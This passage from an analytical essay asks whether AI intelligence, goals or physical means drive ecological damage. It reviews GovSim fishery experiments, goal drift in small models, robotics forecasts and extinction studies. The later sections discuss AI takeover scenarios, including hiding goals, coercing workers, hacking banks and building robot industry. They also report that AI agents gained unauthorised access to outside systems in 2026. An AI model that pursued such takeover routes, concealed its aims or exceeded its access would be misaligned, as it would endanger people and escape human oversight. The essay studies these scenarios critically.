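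Researchers can keep the boats the same and change only who decides how to use them. Piatti, Jin and colleagues did this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five copies of a language model act as fishers who share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they decide in private how much to catch, then see what the others took and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses for good. A group succeeds if it keeps the fishery going for twelve months.

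The fishers can safely take up to half of the stock. If the lake holds h tons and they catch x, then h − x tons remain and grow to 2(h − x), which is at least h only when x is no more than h/2. In a full lake, each fisher can safely take ten tons. If each takes twenty, nothing is left after the first month. Two other versions of the game use the same mathematics but replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean water in a river that factories pollute.

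Piatti and colleagues ran each model fifteen times, five in each version. The results were poor except among the strongest models of the time.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight weaker models | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

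They also tested the models' reasoning separately, with 150 problems for each of four skills. Models that scored higher kept the resource going for longer. The skill most closely linked to survival was choosing a sustainable catch when acting alone, which accounted for 92% of the variation in average survival between models. Even so, no model did this more than 30% of the time. Conversation made up for much of this weakness, and groups that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than groups that could.

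With the tools fixed, greater intelligence appeared to reduce ecological damage. But the stronger models also differed from the weaker ones in other ways. For example, their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to cooperate, and they may have retained more of what people have written about shared fisheries. A correlation across a dozen or so models can't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effects of these other differences.

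Piatti and colleagues tested whether the weaker models lacked foresight by adding a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take before the resource shrank. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The sentence gave the agents information without telling them to care about the fish, so they had probably failed in large part because they didn't work out the consequences of taking too much.

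The same researchers also varied goals while keeping intelligence fixed. They let four copies of GPT-4o, the most successful model, play for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others. The share of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. All five agents were the same model with the same access to the resource, so the drop came from the newcomer's goal and its ignorance of what the group had agreed. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into taking less.

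### What later versions found

These models are now old. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), the first replication, concentrated on the fishery and found much the same pattern. Groups of GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 lasted all twelve months in each of three runs, while smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B failed within two months. With the extra sentence about everyone's catch, GPT-4o-mini lasted twelve months instead of one and took the whole possible catch instead of a sixth of it. Adding that one useful fact helped as much as switching to a much stronger model.

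Efficiency is also a measure of skill, alongside survival. GPT-4o sustained the lake's fish population but caught only 59% of what it safely could have, whereas GPT-4-turbo caught all of it, so the less efficient model was better for the fish.

Curvo and colleagues then tested a mathematically equivalent game in which the agents shared a house that filled up with rubbish, and each had to spend effort on removing it. Nearly all of the models succeeded, including several that had immediately emptied the lake in the fishing game. This weakens the idea that the small models failed at fishing simply because they couldn't do the reasoning. They may have learned from human writing to take turns at household chores, but learned no similar habit for fishing. Success in this game may therefore partly reflect familiarity with a social custom rather than intelligence.

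Mixed groups hint at what might happen if some companies used better AI than others. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents kept the fishery going with one GPT-4o-mini agent among them. After it took too much in the first month, they persuaded it to fish less, and they cut their own catch when necessary. With four GPT-4o-mini agents and one DeepSeek-V3 agent, the fishery collapsed in a month or two because the weaker agents had taken too much before anyone could speak to them.

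Two studies changed the agents' rules for governing themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups that elected a leader did best, and they most often elected agents that aimed to maximise the whole group's reward. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and live under them. The laws could limit catches, move money or expel a member. Rehm tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and had to leave the game if it could not pay for a shortfall from savings, so the results are not comparable with the original ones.

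With plenty of fish, the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, so it is only suggestive. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could yield only 28 units per round, while five agents needed 35. Only 2.5% of groups with laws survived without starvation. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, that share rose to 27.5%, and a measure of overfishing fell from about 58 to 35.

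Extra reasoning and a shared treasury stocked in advance raised survival by the same amount. Extra reasoning also clearly reduced overfishing, a measure the treasury did not improve, but it did so at some fishers' expense. All eleven groups that succeeded with extra reasoning had reduced their membership, while ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five agents in the game. An ecologist and an economist could reasonably disagree about which groups had managed better.

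### Models that drift away from their goals

A controller can also do damage by starting well and then losing track of what it is supposed to do. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, four simple 100-step tasks. The models received a separate score for every objective after each step, and they could not gain by cheating. Each model attempted each task ten times.

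In the sustainability task, a model harvested a renewable food supply that could grow to 20 units. The supply at the next step was (P − h + 1)^1.1, up to that limit, where P was the present supply and h the harvest. Starting from a full supply, a model could take five units at every step indefinitely, because 16^1.1 is about 21, enough to refill the supply. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to let the supply fill up and then take too little. At the end of one run, it was still repeating harvests of two, three and four units, an average of three, when it could have taken five.

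Neither model showed runaway behaviour in this task, but it did appear in tasks with two objectives to balance. In one, a model had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100. GPT-4o mini did this for a while, but in one run it then increased one quantity by larger and larger amounts, ending almost 11,000 units above the target. In another task, each of two goods gave diminishing rewards as its total grew, so it was better to gather some of both. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a mixture, but in one run it gathered only one good from the eleventh step to the end. An explicit hint about balance reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

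Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest, without claiming to know, that models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions more than they follow the instructions, or may default to treating more as always better. The result isn't evidence for instrumental convergence, though it resembles the familiar fear of a machine that maximises one thing at the expense of everything else. The models were losing rewards by their own scoring, not gathering resources for a larger plan, and a more competent system would have stopped.

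The evidence comes from only two small, now outdated models, and the paper presents selected runs without reporting how often each failure occurred. Still, the danger it describes is plausible for ecosystems. Managing a fishery requires balancing this year's catch against next year's stock, and owners may stop checking a controller that has behaved well for forty weeks. In this case, the harm comes from too little intelligence, or too little of the kind needed to keep track of a goal, and improving the model would reduce it.

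### When better planning does more damage

Greater intelligence helped the fish in GovSim because conservation also gave the group a larger catch. A group that empties a full lake in the first month gets 100 tons in total, while one that takes 50 tons a month gets 600 in a year. Anyone who wants fish and can work this out will hold back, provided that the others do too. Overfishing in this game is mostly a mistake, which more capable players make less often.

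The game's generous rules matter a great deal, because its fish double every month, while whales may increase by only a few percent a year. The Canadian mathematician Colin Clark pointed out in 1973 that when a population grows this slowly, a company can make more money by killing all the animals. Suppose 1,000 whales are worth $10,000 each and their number grows by 5% a year. A company that takes only the increase earns $500,000 a year. If it kills every whale and invests the $10 million at 10%, it earns $1 million a year. If the goal is to maximise profit, a better planner would see this sooner.

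The last few animals of a hunted species usually cost more to find than they are worth, which may save them. Blue whales had little of this protection because ships were in the Southern Ocean anyway to hunt other species, and the crews could shoot any blue whale they met.

Even in GovSim, a different time horizon would change the best strategy. If a group knew that the game would end after twelve months and cared only about its catch, it would do best to take 50 tons in each of the first eleven months and all 100 in the last. It would catch 650 tons instead of 600 and leave no fish. Short-sighted players might destroy the lake eleven months earlier.

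If the tools stay the same, more intelligence lowers the damage when the controller's goal depends on a living ecosystem for as far ahead as it plans, and when it can trust or force others to hold back. More intelligence raises the damage when a quick profit is worth more than the ecosystem, when someone else bears the loss, or when the fish had survived only because nobody could find them. This is often the case for tuna captains with echo-sounder buoys. A controller that wanted to destroy a fishery would also do it better with more intelligence.

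If the tools stay fixed, a more intelligent controller can take only so much more from an ecosystem, but it could still do much more harm. If a crude controller already fills 80% of a fishing fleet's holds, a perfect one can increase the catch by at most a quarter. But a good planner could do far more damage to a species, without catching an extra tonne, by sending the same ships to the few places where that species gathers to breed. The catch could fall by more than it could rise, since a wise controller with the right goal could leave the ships in port.

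## Whether intelligence can obtain physical means, and how fast

The case for intelligence as the main driver depends on whether a better planner can get more ships, represented by a high k in the earlier model. Nobody has measured k, but evidence exists on narrower questions, such as how much work robots can do and how well a language model can guide a beginner through laboratory procedures.

The answer also depends on where and when a system starts. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, imagines sending a small data centre to the middle of the Amazon jungle or to 17th-century London, where it could do very little. Today it could rent computers almost anonymously and deal with people by text, voice and video without them knowing it was a machine.

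### Self-sufficient AI

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Lee discuss the most complete physical access AI could have. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, calls it self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough mines, factories, power plants and robots to maintain and expand itself without human mental or physical labour. If a plague killed everyone, such systems could keep their power plants running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make chips for more copies of themselves.

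Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and she wrote in a January 2026 essay that it might exist within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. Both forecasts are personal judgments. Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work at the same time, and AI to become much more intelligent. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and in his experience physical technology always takes longer than people think.

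The idea matters for human extinction because AI systems that killed everyone too early would eventually lose their electricity. Ecosystems don't have this protection, since people can operate the chainsaws and trawlers throughout. With self-sufficient AI, the damage could continue even after people had lost the power to stop it, as plex assumes in arguing that nature would never recover.

Even a capable AI would become self-sufficient only if somebody put it in charge of the machinery. Cotra expects this to happen quickly once the systems are good enough. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because chip makers aren't in a heavily regulated consumer market and AI companies could take over slow suppliers. Her argument is more convincing for AI companies' own research than for mines and power lines, whose owners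 need permits and replace equipment slowly.

### Bad brains or bad bodies

Humanoid robots exist but are not yet very useful, and Cotra asks whether this is because they have bad brains or bad bodies. If the problem is mainly their brains, better software could get far more work out of existing robots, and its owners could copy it to all of them at once. If it is mainly their bodies, even a brilliant system couldn't get much more work out of robots until someone designed and built better ones.

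Cotra leans towards the view that robots need better software more than better bodies, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks that current bodies are far from good enough, especially the hands. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is fairly easy for robots by comparison. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't even have the sensors to record what people feel when they handle objects, so they can't collect the data to train robots on it. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentioned the common reply that robots might make up for poor touch in the way that self-driving cars make up for the limits of cameras. Cameras can't do everything that a human eye does, but the cars also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with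 lasers.

Lee also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger. He compares this with flight, where engineers can build an aeroplane that outperforms birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

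Cotra acknowledges that she doesn't know how much robotic hands matter. She would like to know whether engineers could build a great one for $100 million or whether nobody knows how. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

Robots' limited dexterity would protect ecosystems even less than it protects jobs. Felling trees, dragging nets and spraying fields take little dexterity, and people already do all three with machines that have no hands. Dexterity matters more for repairing those machines and making their electronics. A fleet of logging machines could therefore clear a forest without dexterous robots, but it would depend on human mechanics.

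### What robots do at present

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 new ones during the year, 59% of them in China. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. An AI system that took control of all 5 million robots could disrupt a great deal of manufacturing, but could not send them out to cut down a forest, because most are arms that work at a fixed station.

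*Fabryka przyszłości już działa*, an article on the Polish news site Fronda, cites China's statistics office as saying that China made over 635,000 industrial robots between January and July 2026. That is more than the federation counted for the whole world in all of 2025, so the two organizations are probably not counting the same machines.

Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their number is growing faster. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments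 Surge in China* (2026).

It is less clear what these humanoids do. Smart Analytics Global says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint Research, cited in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, says that entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data are still the main sources of demand, and expects service and industrial work to overtake them within five years. Both could be right only if many of the robots counted as commercial are performing for customers.

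In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou under the slogan "robots build robots". *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that robots help with manufacturing, testing and storage there. According to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, UBTECH's robots sort parts and carry them between stations, while specialised machines, robot arms and people do much of the precise assembly. UBTECH designed the factory to make 10,000 robots a year, but it may not make that many.

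UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from 45 a year earlier, according to *Trung Quốc xây nhà máy 10.000 robot mỗi năm*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. One of its research systems for unloading goods succeeded 75% of the time in a laboratory. If that rate applied to each item, a person would have to handle about a quarter of them. The company has not fully published the figures that would best test Lee's doubts: how long its robots run without stopping, how often people step in, and what maintenance costs. Even those figures would not fully settle whether intelligence or hardware causes the failures, because a robot can drop a box through poor perception or a poor grip.

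### From a prototype to a hundred million robots

About six years before the conversation, Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profit margins slowed their spread, rather than the lack of a major hardware breakthrough.

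Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a humanoid with every important human ability to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. When Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate if such robots existed and production doubled every year, he agreed that falling costs and rising output are predictable once mass production has begun. He thinks reliability is harder to predict. For example, Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

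Rough arithmetic suggests that they differ little about the speed of manufacturing. Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship about 60,000 humanoids in 2026. If that number doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2036. The firm's forecast of half a million a year by 2030 implies slower growth of about 70% a year, which would push that date to 2039. Either date would fit Lee's ten to twenty years if today's humanoids were good enough for that period to have begun, but he says they aren't.

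Repairing robots could matter more than building them. With factories building 100 million robots a year, about 2 million would be working at any time if each lasted a week, and 500 million if each lasted five years.

Lee also expects companies to prefer simpler robots that do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person to carry the parts over or repair the machine. The remaining tasks are scattered around the world, such as working at a particular mine in Chile, climbing a telephone pole, or crawling under a building to connect a cable. Cotra guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people to keep it running. She thinks the number could fall to thousands before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, which would be dangerous because a system might coerce that many people or find that many willing to help. Lee thinks AI would still need far more people than that.

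Automating the last 1% of work matters less for AI's effect on ecosystems than for its self-sufficiency. If machines did 99% of the work that people now do by hand in an industry, the same workforce could run an industry a hundred times as large, given enough materials and energy. That industry would still depend on people in thousands of places. They could shut it down by walking out, but most would have little reason to while it paid their wages. Lee gives good reasons to think that AI will need people for a long time, but those people could still help to clear forests.

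### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. This is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

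Cotra replied that companies would profit from automating such work, so they might train AI systems on it before the knowledge was lost. More intelligent systems, she added, might also learn the work by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving through trial and error. Collier said that replacing scarce experts would be especially profitable in chip making, where manufacturers already struggle to meet demand. Lee agreed that more chip factories would make money, but he was not sure that automation would produce them, because the scarce input may be expertise that nobody can write down.

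Profit is a weaker reason to automate the thousands of firms that supply chip factories, because some are too small to be worth automating separately. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do their work eventually. She thinks robots could learn physical work the way language models learned to code, write essays and answer history questions, which happened at around the same time because developers trained them on a wide range of material. However, that text already existed in enormous quantities, whereas somebody has to record physical skills one task at a time.

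Tacit knowledge protects ecosystems less than it protects the chip industry. Fishing crews and loggers have a lot of it, but an AI system that runs their company doesn't need to learn it. The system can decide only where a fishing ship goes and let the crew handle the nets.

### Advice, hands and automated laboratories

If a system has to rely on people who lack the right skills, it will have to teach them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well language models could do this. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped biology laboratory. A random half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. The participants' only training was in safety and how to use language models. The core sequence of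 tasks modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one in place of anything dangerous.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. For example, 69% of the group with models learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

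Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also often made mistakes about which materials to use that a beginner could hardly have noticed.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The trial's own calculation gave it only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old. But the test was easier than reality because participants didn't have to acquire the materials or set up the laboratory, and they could treat the tasks as separate exercises. The result is good evidence that equipment and advice from a 2025 model were not enough to turn most beginners into competent technicians in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about a system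 that could hire trained technicians.

In two other projects, AI planned the experiments and skilled people or machines carried them out. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, described Robin, a group of AI agents that proposed a drug for a common cause of blindness. The agents chose the experiments and analysed the results, and human scientists did the laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the language model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments to make a protein more cheaply, robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the cost of making the protein had fallen by 40%.

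GPT-5 could test far more mixtures this way than a technician working by hand, which partly answers Kelly's complaint that experiments are slow. But the task suited robots well because it consisted of repeatedly moving small amounts of liquid and measuring the result. People still had to supply the materials, and Ginkgo had spent years building the laboratory before OpenAI connected a model to it. The experiment shows that AI can use such a laboratory well, but not that it could have obtained one.

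### Whether a takeover could start small

Alexey Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers how AI could permanently take over the world without vast superintelligence or nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom. It describes a system that gains power in one country by working through people, builds a large robotic industry there, and only then attacks the rest of humanity. According to Turchin, AI could rule over living people, or destroy both humanity and itself, without robots, but to rule a world without people it would need robots to do the work that people do now.

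Building this industry would be the most dangerous stage for the AI system, because other countries could see it and bomb it. Turchin calls chip factories the main difficulty and guesses the work would take about a year. He also says the robotic industry would have to become about as large as the whole world economy, which makes a year seem much too short. If the country started with 5% of the world's industry and doubled it every year, it would need more than four years to reach that size.

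AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that a system planning to outlive humanity would want to test whether it could run power plants and make chips, since a mistake would be fatal to it. People would notice an AI system making its own chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. AI Impacts admits that this argument assumes the system cares about the distant future. The argument also assumes that what people saw would alarm them. In Critch's production web, companies automate their factories openly because it is profitable, so a system that wanted the same factories might only have to wait for companies to automate them.

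Some people reply that AI could take over before it had an industry of its own. They imagine that everyone has died, leaving one AI system, about as capable as a brilliant human, on a solar-powered chip. It remotely controls two robots, which collect abandoned chips and solar panels to run more copies of the system. The robots also repair each other and build more robots from scrap. The first ones need not be very advanced, since students have built robots for about $20,000 that can cook a meal under remote control. The solar panels would keep working if the electricity grid failed. The system could then take as long as it needed to learn how to make chips, using simpler and slower methods than today's manufacturers could use profitably.

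This is a serious reply to the claim that AI could not survive without human industry, but it depends on how long the leftover equipment lasts. AI Impacts estimates that the chips would work for five to seven years, while people who make this reply say that chips can last for decades. A system could probably make its supply last longer by running only a few chips at a time. Even so, it would grow slowly at first. Two robots doubling every year would become about 65,000 after fifteen years, roughly as many humanoids as companies may ship in 2026, and would take almost 26 years to reach 100 million. People in this scenario would be in much more immediate danger than forests, and ecosystems might recover during this slow growth, until the machines needed the land.

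### Robots that build robots

Growth might become very fast once robots can build more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a possible scenario in which AI first directs human workers so well that physical output rises about tenfold within a few years, and robots then replace the workers. They estimate that robots and factories using today's physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year. Much later, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

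Damon Binder, who works on biosecurity at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for robots by another method. In Forethought's interview *how fast is post agi growth*, he describes using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, needs electricity, and a power plant needs steel. He used the tables to estimate how quickly an economy could duplicate its equipment if labour were free. He estimates about a year, even under cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

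The number of industrial robots is growing by 9% a year, which doubles it about every eight years. At that rate, factories would have nearly 12 million after ten years. If the number doubled every year instead, they would have about 5 billion.

Both estimates assume that robots can replace workers, which Cotra and Lee disagree about. The estimates therefore cover how fast an industrial explosion might go, but not when it could start.

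Lee's point about repairs is also relevant to speed. If an industry makes as many new machines in a year as it already has, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out that year, the total is multiplied by 2 − d.

| Machines that wear out each year | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 1.7 years |
| 90% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 100% | none | never |

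The explosion would hardly be slower if machines lasted several years, but it wouldn't happen if they lasted only one. More intelligence could help design longer-lasting machines, but engineers would have to run them for a while to find out how long they lasted.

Another objection is that industry can expand only as fast as its slowest essential part. Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and he may be right, since the Earth's crust contains enormous amounts of common metals. But a new mine often takes more than ten years to open, even where ore is plentiful. Much of that time is spent getting permits and finance, which a government in a hurry could speed up. Digging, building roads and connecting electricity would still take time.

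People might also decide not to grow so fast. Binder thinks such restraint would be unstable because competitors would gain wealth and military power from growing faster. The same pressure drives Critch's production web, and it makes it hard for any country acting alone to protect its forests. But an economy that doubled every year would be hard to miss, and governments would have strong reasons to negotiate limits before a rival became too powerful to stop.

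If an industrial explosion did happen, it would be very dangerous for ecosystems even if nobody intended harm. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1% of the Earth's habitable land. If they grew in step with industry, they would need more than all of it after seven doublings. Industry could use land more efficiently or build in deserts and at sea, which might delay this by a few doublings, but waste heat would eventually limit growth too. Binder also expects a fast-growing economy to prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. A factory doesn't need to last fifty years if a much better one will replace it in five, so such an economy might produce a great deal of waste.

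### Fast routes and slow routes

A system can gain control of physical means fastest where people and equipment are already at work. If a fishing company has put an AI adviser in charge of its routes, its ships can change course the same day the AI changes a route. A system with money could hire trained staff within weeks and, unlike the models in Hong's trial, would not have to teach them a trade. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes they would refuse.

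Breaking into computers could be faster still. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had gained access to outside computer systems without authorisation. These incidents are evidence that AI can gain digital access, but they do not show that it can gain control of factories or land. An AI system that broke into a shipping company's email could read the captain's orders and perhaps forge new ones, but it could not move a ship unless the captain obeyed or the same network controlled the steering.

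Getting more equipment takes longer. A shipyard usually needs a year or more to build a large fishing vessel, and a better planner can't shorten that by much, although it may find a second-hand vessel sooner. A new industry run by robots would take longer still. Even if it doubled every year, it would need about seven years to grow a hundredfold, and it couldn't start until someone had built good enough robots. If Lee is right, such robots may be decades away.

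On present evidence, therefore, k over weeks or months is low for building new industry but could be much higher for using existing ships, staff and money. Over ten years or more, k might be high for both. A system that relied on existing equipment could never control more than people already own, though that includes enough fishing vessels to empty a sea of fish. It would lose much of that equipment if people stopped cooperating.

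## Which factor is scarce in each scenario of ecological catastrophe

Fishing vessels can deplete the fish in a sea, but a mass extinction would need something that alters most of the planet or spreads by itself. Writers on AI risk have proposed nuclear war, potent greenhouse gases, engineered organisms, self-copying machines, and industry that never stops growing as possible causes. In each case, an AI system might lack the knowledge, the equipment, or the authority to use equipment that already exists.

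### RAND's study of human extinction

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND study that stressed control of key physical systems. Vermeer describes their approach in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, because people are so adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove it with three scenarios: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

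The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND as finding "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" through nuclear war. RAND could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. It called deliberate heating a true extinction threat, though it found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

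RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things, and that the attempt would fail if any of them was missing:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people to support it.

RAND's list of four requirements for AI to cause human extinction includes goals, physical means and intelligence. Since RAND treats all four as necessary, its study can't show which is the main driver of human extinction. But an ecological catastrophe can happen without most of them.

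Vermeer says that none of the human extinction scenarios could happen by accident. People hide, adapt and fight back, so something would have to pursue the last survivors on purpose. Wild species do far less to defend themselves, and people have already driven many of them extinct without meaning to. The fourth requirement also matters less, because people can keep operating the machines that damage ecosystems. Concealment matters only if someone would otherwise intervene, and people often don't when the damage is legal and profitable.

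Control of physical systems is the best-supported requirement for an AI to cause ecological catastrophe, although people could operate those systems on the AI's advice. Ecological catastrophe isn't always easier to cause than human extinction, since a pathogen that killed every human might leave other species better off.

### The reply that control gives unlimited time

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that RAND set the bar too high by asking how a system could kill everyone directly, since those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once an AI system had control, the Observatory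 says, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

The example gives the intelligence view less support than it seems to, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and had aircraft ready to bomb more cities. The 0.01% figure counts deaths and leaves out the military equipment behind the threat. The Observatory also suggests that a system could manipulate people's beliefs, or hack banks and hire whomever it needed, which would take less equipment. It describes this as speculative and says that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it.

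The point about time is stronger, and it matters more for ecosystems than for people. Vermeer dismisses ordinary climate change as an extinction threat because people could move to new places, even the poles, but a coral reef can't move. A system with lasting control could destroy most ecosystems without any new weapon, using familiar methods such as clearing land and burning fuel for several centuries. One reader who defended the post wrote that the system would have billions of years, which is far more than it would need. Still, having the time to destroy ecosystems is not a reason to do it, so this argument depends heavily on the system's goals.

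### Nuclear winter

Smoke from a nuclear war could harm ecosystems far from any explosion. Some of the soot from burning cities might reach the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight for years, leaving the Earth's surface darker and colder. This is the nuclear winter hypothesis, which scientists first modelled in the 1980s.

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the research since then. In the models it cites, nuclear war puts between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere and cools the world by between 1°C and 15°C, with the lowest temperatures about three years after the war. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled it by 0.5°C. In the worst case, the sunlight that plants and algae can use falls by about 60% in the first year, from 62 to 25 watts per square metre, and takes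 around ten years to recover. About eight years after the war, the soot would have cleared but the ozone layer would not have recovered, so 10% to 20% more harmful ultraviolet light would reach the surface for roughly four years.

Forests in cold regions would probably grow less, while grasslands and deserts might have moister soil because less water would evaporate. In the ocean, colder surface water would sink and bring up nutrients from below, but there would be too little light for algae to make full use of them. Corals would have more trouble building their skeletons for at least fifteen years. Wild plants and animals might move into abandoned fields, but people might also clear tropical forests to replace lost harvests. Nobody has modelled the effects on rivers and lakes, and the review did not cover radioactive fallout.

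*Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future* projects that 12% to 14% of animal species would die out even without a nuclear war, and 28% to 31% with a major one. In its worst case, the losses are 23% to 33% without a war and 43% to 51% with one. A major war would therefore add many extinctions, but even the highest figure is well below the three quarters that often defines a mass extinction. The projection is rough, partly because ecologists have studied gradual warming much more than sudden cooling.

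The largest dispute concerns the soot. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their judgment. He may be right, but that wouldn't settle how high the smoke would rise, which depends on how much of a modern city would burn and how hot the fires would get. Researchers know little about either. A United Nations panel plans to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

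The number of weapons assumed in the models also matters. The National Academies criticise earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than now exist, and propose 2,000 as a plausible number for a large war. They also say a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it.

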